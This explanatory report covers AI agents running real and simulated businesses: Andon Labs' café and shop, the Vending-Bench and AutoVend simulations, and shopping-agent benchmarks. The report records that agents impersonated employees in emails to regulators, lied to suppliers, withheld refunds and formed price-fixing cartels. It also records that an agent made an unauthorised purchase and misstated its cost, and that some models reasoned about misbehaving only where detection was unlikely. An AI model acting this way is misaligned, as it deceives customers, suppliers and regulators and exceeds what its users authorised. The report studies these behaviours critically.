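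The café took 10,000 Swedish kronor, or about $1,068, in its first week, Backlund told Observer. PYMNTS gives 44,000 kronor, or about $4,659, for the first two weeks. If both figures are right, sales more than tripled in the second week. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports sales of over $5,700 since the opening, with less than $5,000 of the original budget left. The deposit alone was more than twice the café's total sales at that point, so PYMNTS's claim that business "boomed" is at best true of sales. Many of the 50 to 80 daily customers came out of curiosity about the AI, and nobody knows how many would return once the novelty wore off.

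In Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, one barista called his salary good but complained that Mona messaged him at all hours of the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for purchases himself. The last complaint matters for accountability because an employee who pays for the café's supplies is lending money to his employer. Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' other founder, replied that examining such issues was part of the experiment. He praised the salary Mona had chosen and said the company would have stepped in if it had been low.

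Mona also dealt with people who had not agreed to take part in an experiment. It applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit through an online service that did not require BankID, the electronic identity most Swedes use. It attached a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back for revision. After making ordering mistakes, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY". Observer reports that Mona posed as an Andon Labs employee when it applied for an alcohol licence because it believed officials would give priority to a human. PYMNTS reports that it impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators.

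Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, considers it unethical to take up strangers' time in this way. He wants a human to approve any outgoing action that affects other people. Backlund defended the shop's early mistakes by saying that the company wanted to show the world what would soon be possible. That is a reason to run such experiments, but it does not explain why the police or a wholesaler should have to deal with the consequences. Requiring approval for emails to officials would have left the rest of the experiment intact and given somebody a chance to catch the impersonation.

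### The dismissal

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss a worker, which the company believed was the first time an AI manager had done so. The events behind the announcement took place over several months.

Luna had written an employee handbook when it set up the shop. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. At that rate, the third late arrival, which should have led to a written warning, would normally come by the fourth or fifth shift.

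The handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory, as Andon Labs put it, so for months the agent gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no contractual action. The employee later asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna approved the trip and then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought the snacks anyway. Luna also told the employee to "STOP" when they were about to leave the shop unattended.

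Andon Labs eventually intervened by asking Luna to search its memory for its own rules and then assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended ending the employment. According to Stan, people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026) adds that Luna thought a conversation with a person would be best. But Barmann says Luna ran the termination process and informed the employee and the rest of the staff. The agent may have prepared the steps while a human held the conversation, but it is unclear from the accounts who did what.

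Luna then recommended a replacement too quickly. The candidate was possibly underqualified and had already missed a first interview, even though Luna had dismissed someone for being unreliable.

Petersson said that a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner, which is plausible given the attendance record. It is less clear how much of the decision was Luna's own. Luna was told to find the lateness rule and then asked whether a person with this record still fit, which strongly hinted at dismissal, and Claude models in Project Vend had often gone along with people's suggestions. Barmann also had the impression that the humans had led the agent to its decision. Andon Labs could have tested this by giving copies of the agent the same record with either a neutral question or one that hinted at keeping the worker, and counting how many chose dismissal. It has reported no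 such test, and acknowledges that this was a single event in which it had to remind Luna to act.

The case also provides little evidence about whether AI managers will be harsh. Petersson worries that developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly, and that people may not want to live with such managers. At Andon Market, the problem was months of leniency, which suited the employee who arrived late but left customers facing a locked door. An agent that forgets its own disciplinary rules could just as easily forget the rules that protect staff, as Mona did with holiday requests.

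Colleagues did not seem frightened. One part-time worker told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had and called his manager "a damn near non-entity". He described the dismissed colleague as unreliable and was more worried about Luna's failure to make money. Johnson had earlier called Luna a decent boss, and with its approval he started a programme for local artists to show their paintings. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that other workers were much angrier and called the experience "nauseating and disgusting". Too few people have worked for Luna for these comments to show what staff generally think.

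### Who was making the decisions?

Petersson told Fortune in June that agents were already running real businesses without a single human decision-maker, Lichtenberg reports. The *Andon Labs* profile on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor that backs the company, likewise advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop".

For routine matters the description seems roughly right. Nobody at Andon Labs had to approve an order of greeting cards or a change to Tuesday's shifts, and anyone approving every order would presumably have stopped the café's order of eggs. But people chose the city, the premises and the model, and agreed to pay the rent. They guaranteed the staff's wages and were ready to overrule a low salary. The dismissal might not have happened if they hadn't decided that the employee's conduct needed a review. They also told the agent which rules to look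 for and had the final say on its recommendation.

It is hard to tell how much the final review limited Luna's control. If Andon Labs would have accepted any recommendation, the review was a formality and Luna had effective control once somebody had asked the question, but the agent was closer to an adviser if the company would have refused an unfair dismissal. Andon Labs stresses that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone, which suggests Luna was closer to an adviser but fits poorly with the claim that there are no human decision-makers.

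The same difficulty applies to Petersson's remark that the Stockholm café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. The workplace they inspected had a human-run company as its legal employer and a promise to correct bad pay, so the result does not show that Mona would have met the same standard alone.

### Andon Labs' stake in the results

That June, Petersson also claimed that humans could hardly run the vending machine in Anthropic's office much better than an agent. In the same interview he conceded that agents are better suited to simpler businesses and that the shop and café were messier because they involved contractors, baristas and regulators. An office vending machine needs no shopfront or sales staff, and Andon Labs attributes the early losses at Andon Market and Andon Café to rent and wages. The losses therefore do not contradict his claim about the vending machine,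 but they cast doubt on his forecast that agents are about two years from being able to run a company like Walmart, since an agent had not yet made one small gift shop profitable.

Andon Labs has a commercial interest in how people read these results. It earns money by testing AI developers' models on real tasks, and on 14 September 2026 it launched Pion, the platform on which it runs its own businesses. A Pion user sets a general direction, and an agent called Andonos divides the work among other agents, which have access to email, a phone line, a browser, a secure computer terminal and bank accounts. *Andon Labs lance Pion*, an article on the French site Developpez, describes the platform as a research preview with a waiting list. According to iXBT, Andon Labs is also offering some teams grants to test it.

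In its launch message, Andon Labs asked how much Pion could make by running other companies, and called the set-up trivial. Yet its own shop and café had not made a profit on the platform. The company says both improved as it adopted newer models, but it has published no accounts showing by how much.

Most of what is known about the two businesses comes from Andon Labs, including the café's sales, the text of the attendance policy and the account of the dismissal. The company has published embarrassing details, such as the forgotten handbook, which is some reason to trust it. But entertaining mistakes also bring publicity, and Barmann suspects that the shop exists mainly as marketing. Reporters and employees have independently confirmed the odd stock, the dismissal and some details of daily work. Nobody outside the company has reported checking the finances, or counted how often its staff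 intervened.

That count would matter a great deal to Pion's users. Andon Labs calls automated monitoring its highest priority, but at Andon Market its own people settled the pay for cancelled shifts and prompted the review of the late employee. A firm that took up the offer to set a general direction and leave the rest to the agents would have to supply such people itself and include their wages in its running costs.

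## What do simulated businesses show about competence and honesty?

In a simulation, researchers can give every model the same business several times, which they can't do with a real shop like Andon Market. The best agents now make steady profits from one simulated vending machine, but a conventional stock-control program beat four of the five agents that ran a network of twenty machines. Several of the profitable agents lied to suppliers or fixed prices with competitors, while others did well without lying.

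### One machine for one year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and 365 simulated days to run a vending machine in San Francisco. The agent searches for wholesalers, bargains with them by email, pays for orders, moves deliveries from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. Card payments reach the bank account automatically, but the agent has to collect the cash. The site costs $2 a day, and a run ends early if the agent misses this fee for more than ten days in a row.

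The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Unsold stock adds nothing to the score, so a sensible agent stops buying before the end. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the model produces 60 to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words). That is far more than a context window holds, so the agent relies on notes and reminders.

Andon Labs added several difficulties to the simulation after running its real machines. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try bait-and-switch tactics, and even the honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds.

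### How long runs broke down

The original benchmark was simpler, and agents often failed it in stranger ways. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed. An agent would misread a delivery schedule or forget an order. Some then went into "meltdown" loops, writing messages largely unrelated to the business, and rarely recovered.

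Petersson found no clear correlation between when the context window filled up and when the failures occurred, so a full window does not seem to explain them.

Later evidence on memory is mixed. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did much better when it reasoned less. At its maximum setting it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as at the setting below, so its context window filled sooner and the scaffold had to compact the contents (replace them with a shorter version) more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects this made the agent forget more. However, the effect isn't general, since Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 earned roughly the same at every reasoning setting.

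Opus 4.8's mistakes were mostly poor business decisions. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as its predecessor, Opus 4.7, did, and in one run it spent over $9,000 on a supplier's "membership". It often left its vending machine mostly empty. When it competed with other agents, it priced Coke well above theirs and wrote about "premium positioning" after sales had stopped. It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run.

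### Scores up to September 2026

On 23 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard with an average balance of $15,515. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 had overtaken Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with just over $8,000 to Gemini's just under $5,500, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Claude Opus 5 raised the record to $11,182 in July.

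Andon Labs fits a straight line through the leading models and finds that the record has risen by $822 a month. This line leaves out every new model that did worse than an older one. Opus 4.8 earned much less than Opus 4.7, and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235 over six runs, almost $2,000 less than Opus 5. A firm that always switched to its supplier's newest model would have seen its earnings fall twice in 2026.

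Small differences on the leaderboard mean little. Opus 5 is $245 ahead of Opus 4.7, but its score has a margin of ±$2,094, so five runs are too few to tell which is better. The final balance also leaves out the cost of running the model. A simulated year costs $810 with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with the smaller GPT-6 Sol, whose final balance averaged $14,428. After subtracting these fees, Astra's lead over Sol shrinks from nearly $1,100 to about $380.

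Even the best agents make far less than the simulation allows. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. Astra reached about a quarter of that. The estimate assumes good play, so it does not show how an ordinary shopkeeper would do.

Simulated customers also turn up without any advertising. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents have to come up with their own businesses and find real buyers. The first five businesses on its page, including a service for same-day funeral programmes, had made a total of 11 sales and lost $1,013. The results suggest that a high score on Vending-Bench 2 is poor evidence that an agent can create demand, although many human start-ups also start with few sales and a loss.

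### Twenty machines and a conventional program

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five language-model agents with an ordinary stock-control program. This comparison can help show whether a firm needs a language model, which a leaderboard of language models cannot. The agents and the program each ran 20 vending machines at factories, homes, hotels, offices and campuses for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan and choosing from 1,372 products.

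The machines share one warehouse. Orders take three days to arrive there, and stock earns nothing until somebody takes it to a machine. Each visit costs 35 yuan, regardless of how much the visitor loads. The agent also pays rent on every unit in the warehouse and a fine of 1,000 yuan for each expired item it sells. The score is net assets (cash plus the cost of all unexpired stock), so buying goods doesn't change it, and it rises only when the agent sells goods for more than they cost.

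The simulator gives every product in a machine an attraction, which depends on its popularity, its price, how full the machine is and whether at least five units are on display. If customers' price sensitivity (the elasticity) is 3, a 10% price rise multiplies a product's attraction by 1.1^−3, or about 0.75. Let *W* be the total attraction of everything in the machine and *U* a fixed weight for buying nothing. The expected number of purchase attempts on an average day is *UW*/(*U* + *W*). This is close to *W* when *W* is small and levels off towards *U* as *W* grows, so restocking a nearly empty machine pays well, but a further visit adds little once *W* is large.

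Shi and colleagues fitted this model to six months of sales records from 99 real machines. In a test on later weeks, it reproduced total sales to within 0.7%, although its weekly errors for individual machines averaged about 47% of sales. They chose the price sensitivities themselves and did not check them against data, so the findings about stock are better supported than those about pricing.

The stock-control program uses the newsvendor rule, which economists had worked out by 1951. A newspaper seller has to decide each morning how many copies to buy. If each missed sale loses a profit of *a* and each unsold copy loses *b*, the seller should stock enough to cover demand with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). With a profit of 3 yuan and a loss of 1 yuan, the seller should stock enough to meet demand on three days out of four.

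The program estimates demand and its variability from the previous 30 days, sets a target for each product, and refills the machines once a week. Before ordering, it allows for the delivery time and counts what is already in the warehouse or on its way. It chooses products by their past sales and tests whether price changes raise gross profit. It uses only information that the agents could also see.

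Only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program, and it did so in all three of its runs. All 12 other runs still finished with more than the starting 40,000 yuan.

| Who ran the machines | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Product choice score | Stock wasted | Pricing loss (yuan per machine per day) | Average shelf fill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 0.99 | 0.60% | 30.18 | 89% |
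| Stock-control program | 211 | 1.03 | 0.17% | 4.32 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 0.82 | 0.27% | 2.45 | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 0.62 | 1.85% | 4.22 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 0.50 | 0.16% | 1.32 | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 0.66 | 0.60% | 3.29 | 42% |

The product choice score compares the expected profit from an agent's range of goods with the expected profit from a reference range. The pricing loss is the profit the agent missed by not charging the best prices for the goods in the machine.

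### Why better metrics did not bring growth

Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted the least stock, set the best prices and earned the most gross profit per yuan of stock, yet it finished second from last. Its machines were completely empty on a quarter of machine-days, sometimes while the right goods were in the warehouse. An agent that stocks very little has little to waste, and the pricing measure takes the stock as given, so it doesn't penalise an agent for having almost nothing to sell.

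GPT-6.1 Sol, by contrast, kept its machines nearly full and chose products well, which more than made up for the worst pricing in the test. It could have earned about 7% more just by moving its existing product ranges between sites, compared with 2.6% for the stock-control program. An operator who judged these agents by waste or pricing alone would have picked the wrong one.

Most of the businesses also did not grow faster as the agents gained experience. In 13 of the 15 runs, net assets grew more slowly between days 136 and 165 than between days 16 and 45, even though several agents had improved on individual measures. DeepSeek's agent earned more gross profit in the later period, but higher warehouse rent and more visits used up most of the gain. In one run, the agent paid 35 yuan to add four items to a campus machine that had made 5.14 yuan of gross profit since the previous visit. The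 season and the state of the stock had also changed, so the slowdown does not prove that the agents learned nothing.

Agents also failed because they didn't make simple checks. In one run, Kimi K3 repeated the same order of 21 products six times. The order included 80 more units of a product that had not sold for weeks, even though 2,158 were already in the warehouse. On day 163, GLM's agent tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when only three units were left. It corrected the mistake, then made the same request five days later. Claudius had similarly brought back the discount codes it had agreed to abolish.

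A conventional program makes such checks every time and costs almost nothing to run. A firm might therefore do best to let an agent choose products and use a formula for reordering, but Shi and colleagues did not test this combination. They ran each model three times in a single simulated world, and did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Better models may beat the program more often, as GPT-6.1 Sol did, but that agent cost about 80 times as much to run as DeepSeek's for about 2.9 times the growth.

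### Invented quotes and unpaid refunds

Models in Vending-Bench 2 made some of their money by lying to suppliers. Models often give wrong prices by mistake, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This definition excludes most of the made-up claims seen in Project Vend.

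In two runs, Opus 5.5 told suppliers that it had been paying less than it really had. In one, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices for months, though it had dealt with that distributor for only about three weeks. In the other, it was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier refused to lower the price to $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price.

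Claude models had done this since at least February. According to Claude World, a fan site that relayed Andon Labs' findings, Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from that firm, when it was also buying from competitors, and got a 40% price cut. Opus 4.6 also avoided paying refunds. In its review of the year, it listed "refund avoidance" as a success that had saved hundreds of dollars, a modest amount compared with its final balance of about $8,000.

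Opus 4.7 continued to lie to suppliers and deny refunds. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented quotes and paid customers just $8.54 in refunds across six games against other agents. GPT-6 Sol was the first OpenAI model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods it had never paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. xAI's Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes of not telling suppliers about duplicate shipments. A written policy is more worrying than a single lie because the agent will read it again and repeat the conduct.

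Other models were more honest. Andon Labs found that the prices GPT-5.5 cited to suppliers were real and that GPT-6 Astra never lied. Andon Labs also found no deception by Opus 4.8.

### Price-fixing in the Arena

Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents in charge of competing vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money, but each has its own score. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the agents know that their rivals are AIs, but human pseudonyms hide which model runs which machine. The agents have a tool for reporting unfair behaviour to the management.

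In February, Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its competitors into a cartel to keep prices up, and bottled water rose to $3. It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers, denied this months later, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to competitors that had run short. Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview also joined cartels and used their control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often. In one game, its reasoning addressed whether fixing prices was collusion that somebody might report, and concluded that the rules did not forbid it. It then raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It often threatened a price war against agents that charged less than the agreed price.

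Claude Fable 5 started every cartel in five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted some of its invitations and GPT-5.5 accepted none. In one game, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then considered proposing it as "market stabilization" with plausible deniability. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the difference is only suggestive. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and Andon Labs found that the share of its emails attempting coordination was more than twice as high.

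Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games in July, but it also broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Breaking a price agreement deceives the other sellers but lowers prices for customers, so the number of broken truces and the number of cartels measure different harms.

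Press accounts confused the scores from these games. Vending Times reported that Opus 5 had the highest average balance of the three models in the Arena competition, at $11,182, but Andon Labs lists that figure as Opus 5's average when it runs a machine alone. According to TechFeed, GPT-5.6 Sol came first in the Arena with about $7,400, Opus 5 second with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 third with about $3,200. The article TechFeed summarised had a headline saying that Opus 5 colluded "to win", although it came second.

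Two months later, Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, its opponents in four games, did not collude either. All three models nevertheless lied to suppliers.

| Model | Average balance alone | Suppliers and customers | Other sellers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Invented quotes, withheld refunds | Organised a cartel |
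| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Lied to suppliers, denied refunds | Joined in price-fixing |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices | Never accepted collusion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Well below Opus 4.7 | No deception found | Fixed prices, but less often |
| Claude Fable 5 | Well below Opus 4.7 | Invented a competing quote | Started every cartel in five games |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, paid almost no refunds | Cartels in all six games, 11 broken truces |
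| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | No lies to suppliers found | Suggested a minimum price, two broken truces |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept unpaid goods | No collusion |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented quotes, refused refunds | Rejected collusion about thirty times |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers, refused most refunds | No collusion, but lied to rivals |

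### Did misconduct pay?

Individual lies often made money, as the 40% discount and the matched soda price show. But the most honest models did not consistently earn less. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score of all. GPT-5.5 made about $3,400 less than Opus 4.7 when each ran a machine alone, but beat it in the Arena. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) describes GPT-5.5's tactics there as clean. That article relies on a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but Andon Labs' own posts also describe GPT-5.5 as well behaved. Fable 5 started all the cartels in its games and finished last.

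Opus 4.8 stopped lying and earned far less than Opus 4.7, but honesty explains at most part of the difference. Opus 4.8 accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and honesty may be part of the reason. It also sent $9,000 to a fraudulent wholesaler and left the machine empty, which honesty does not explain. Comparing the two models cannot separate the effect of honesty from the effect of skill, because they differ in both. Running one model with and without an instruction never to lie would give a much better estimate of how much money the lies earned.

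### From the simulation to real firms

The agents had strong reasons to cheat. Under their instructions, only the final bank balance counts. In the Arena games that Andon Labs ran with Mythos Preview, agents were also told that all but the most profitable would be shut down, according to notes on Anthropic's report about that model. The rates of lying and collusion therefore can't be applied to an agent whose operator has also told it to deal honestly. However, the pressure doesn't fully explain the cheating, since GPT-5.5 had the same goal and refused to collude. Real operators also tell agents to make a profit, as Anthropic told Claudius and Andon Labs told Luna, and some will not think to add a rule against lying.

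Enforcement is weaker in the simulation than in most real markets. A real customer who is refused a refund can ask for a chargeback, and a competition authority can investigate a cartel, whoever is liable for it. Misconduct would therefore probably earn less in a real business than in Vending-Bench 2. Some models might also behave better if they expected punishment. Opus 4.8 once turned down a price agreement because it was "risky and probably against the rules", and Andon Labs thinks its refusals generally came from fear of the consequences. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics and integrity when it refused.

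Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoided the misconduct that was easiest to detect rather than the most harmful. Fable 5 may instead have learned to treat fraud as a crime more firmly than it learned to avoid informal price agreements. If Andon Labs is right, stricter enforcement could push agents towards misconduct that is harder to prove, such as unwritten price agreements, because fear of punishment restrains an agent only where it expects somebody to notice.

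The models' awareness of the simulation is harder to correct for. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". An agent that lies only to people it believes are imaginary might be honest with real ones, in which case the benchmark would overstate the danger. But Opus 4.8 speculated about what punishments the simulation might contain, and an agent that suspects its honesty is being tested may behave better than it would in a real shop. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the Arena's figures could be too high or too low for real firms.

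An agent that behaves well only when it believes the situation is real may behave badly if it mistakes a real situation for a simulation. In a context window, a real wholesaler's email looks much like a simulated one, and Claudius mistook Andon Labs' staff for its wholesaler. Luna's undisclosed job interviews and Mona's reported impersonation of employees show that agents can also be tactically dishonest outside simulations, though these cases are too few to estimate how often.

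## How well do agents buy, bargain and trade for someone else?

On recent difficult tests, the best shopping agents complete about 60% of their tasks. An order can meet every stated requirement and still be a poor purchase, because a product's position on the page can sway an agent more than a modest difference in price. In bargaining, a stronger model usually gets better terms than a weaker one from the same developer, and some older models often accept deals that lose money.

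### One task and its score

τ-bench, the test that introduced pass^k, puts the agent behind the counter as a shop's customer-service agent. A second language model plays the customer from written instructions. The agent gets the shop's policy and tools for reading and changing its order records. The original version has 115 retail tasks, according to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), and the revised version has 114, according to *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026).

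Suppose a customer wants to return a kettle and change the colour of a lamp in a later order. When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's records with the only result that counts as correct. It also searches the agent's replies for any facts the customer needed, such as the refund amount. An agent that handles the lamp correctly but refunds the kettle to the wrong card fails the whole task.

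This scoring works only if each task has one correct result. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, reports that τ-bench still contains tasks that are impossible to solve or have no single correct outcome, and that its way of combining scores makes some models look better than they are. *Lost in Simulation* argues that language models are unreliable stand-ins for human customers. Small differences between high scores are therefore weak evidence of which agent would serve real customers better.

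### Requirements the buyer did not state

Other benchmarks test agents as buyers. In WebShop, an early example by Yao, Chen and colleagues, agents shop from written instructions. Real shoppers rarely state everything they want, so *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) divides each task's requirements among the request, a stored customer profile, and answers that the agent gets only by asking. For the child's helmet, the request might give the age and price limit, the profile might give the head size, and the agent might learn only by asking that the child rides at dusk and needs a bright colour.

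The agent searches real Amazon products and reviews and must choose one product within 100 tool calls. The grader checks each requirement separately and records where it came from, so a developer can see whether the agent ignored the request, skipped the profile or failed to ask. Across 662 tasks, the best of seven models achieved 57.1% accuracy, and the models met hidden requirements less often than visible ones.

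Filling a basket with several items is about as hard. In *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), agents have to do this within a budget while using coupons, and the best of 22 configurations succeeded on 61.2% of 291 tasks.

All-or-nothing scores can understate how well an agent handled the individual requirements, because missing one fails the whole task. In *ShopSimulator* (2026), GPT-5 fully succeeded on less than 35% of tasks, but every model scored much higher on a looser measure, which suggests that many choices were nearly right. A buyer may accept a helmet in the wrong shade of blue, but not one in the wrong size.

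In *Shopping Companion*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on shopping tasks that required remembering a customer's tastes from earlier conversations. GPT-5 succeeded less than 70% of the time. Agents failed mainly because they invented preferences, which misdirected every later step, and because they didn't check products carefully enough against the requirements. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for these tasks consistently beat strong general models, so some of these failures come from a lack of specific training.

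Agents also lose track when customers change their minds. In *RealWorldShop* (2026), performance fell when customers changed a requirement, rejected a recommendation or rearranged a bundle. The paper scored both single replies and whole shopping sessions. GPT-5 averaged 1.45 for replies and 1.20 for sessions, and every other system also scored lower on sessions. An operator who checks quality by sampling individual replies would therefore overestimate how well the agent shops.

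Success also depends heavily on the type of task. *ShopGym* (2026) tested GPT-5 on three real online shops and on simulated copies of them:

| Task | Success on real shops | Success on copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find an exact product | 100% | 100% |
| Find a substitute | 88.9% | 93.3% |
| Browse a collection | 80.0% | 77.8% |
| Filter products | 66.7% | 75.8% |
| Complete several steps | 60.4% | 55.6% |
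| Look up the returns policy | 44.4% | 66.7% |
| Look up the shipping policy | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| All tasks | 72.7% | 72.4% |

On average, the copies were almost exactly as hard as the real shops, but they were much easier for questions about returns. The policy results are all multiples of one ninth, so each may come from as few as nine attempts. If the weakness is real, it matters to buyers, because the returns policy determines whether they can undo a bad purchase. OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5, so these figures probably understate what current agents can do.

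### Eggs that nobody ordered

Benchmark tasks usually require an agent to buy something, so they can miss purchases that nobody wanted. In a 2025 Washington Post column (reprinted in the NZ Herald), Geoffrey Fowler described asking OpenAI's Operator, an early web-browsing agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator found some for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, then moved to the grocery service Instacart. Fowler left his computer, and a few minutes later he learned from his credit card app that Operator had bought eggs.

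The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* lists this as an unauthorised transaction of $31.43. The eggs cost $13.19, more than twice the price on the first site. The other $18.24 went on a delivery fee, service fees, a tip, a priority fee and a bag. Operator then incorrectly reported the total to Fowler as $19.68.

Fowler had logged in to the grocery sites so that Operator could search them, but his accounts also held his saved cards, so the agent could pay as well. OpenAI said Operator should have asked for confirmation before any purchase and had fallen short of its safeguards. The company promised to improve how the model recognised ambiguous situations in which it should ask the user. This suggests the approval step depended at least partly on the model's judgement, so the same misunderstanding that led it to buy the eggs could also have led it to skip asking for confirmation.

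Operator also misread prices. When Fowler asked for a cheaper internet plan, it reported one at $13 a month. The site had offered $13 off his existing bill, and the agent had missed the minus sign. After Fowler questioned the figure, it gave the right total and warned him that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period.

### When a correct order is a poor purchase

Suppose the agent buys a helmet that fits, costs $38 and arrives on Friday. The purchase meets every condition the parent set, and the parent would probably have approved it. But if the shop listed the same helmet for $29 one row down, the parent has overpaid by $9 without knowing it.

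In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to study how AI agents choose products. The shop displays eight products in two rows of four, with listings copied from Amazon. They covered eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. The main models they tested were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

These agents almost always obeyed a stated budget, colour or brand. They did less well when the instructions left the choice open. In one test, the products were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher. Claude Sonnet 4 missed the higher-rated product 28.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15% of the time. An agent choosing at random would miss it 87.5% of the time. The newer models did better at spotting a slightly cheaper product, but GPT-4.1 still missed it in about 9% of trials.

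Allouah and colleagues then shuffled the products 500 times per category, while also varying prices, ratings, review counts and labels. Because the assignment was random, a product's label, for example, was unrelated to its quality, so any average change in choices came from the label itself.

To measure each effect, they fitted a conditional logit model, which gives every product a score *U*. A product's chance of being the agent's choice is e^*U* divided by the sum of e^*U* over all eight products. Take a product that the agent would normally choose 10% of the time, so that it has a weight of 1 and its rivals have a combined weight of 9. For Claude Sonnet 4, the label "Overall Pick" adds 1.06 to the score, which multiplies the product's weight by e^1.06, or 2.89. Its chance rises to 2.89/(2.89 + 9), or 24.3%. The same calculation gives the other effects:

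| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price 10% higher | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Moved from bottom row to top | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a place in the top row helped a seller as much, or nearly as much, as halving the price. Some of this could be sensible, since real shops often put better matches first and award badges to good products. But GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the last two, so these preferences can't all reflect how shops rank their goods.

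Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced their position bias. The bias also persisted when they received a plain list of product data instead of a web page, so they were not simply misreading the screen. Telling them to put price first, as a buyer who cares about price should, made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by badges, although some position bias remained.

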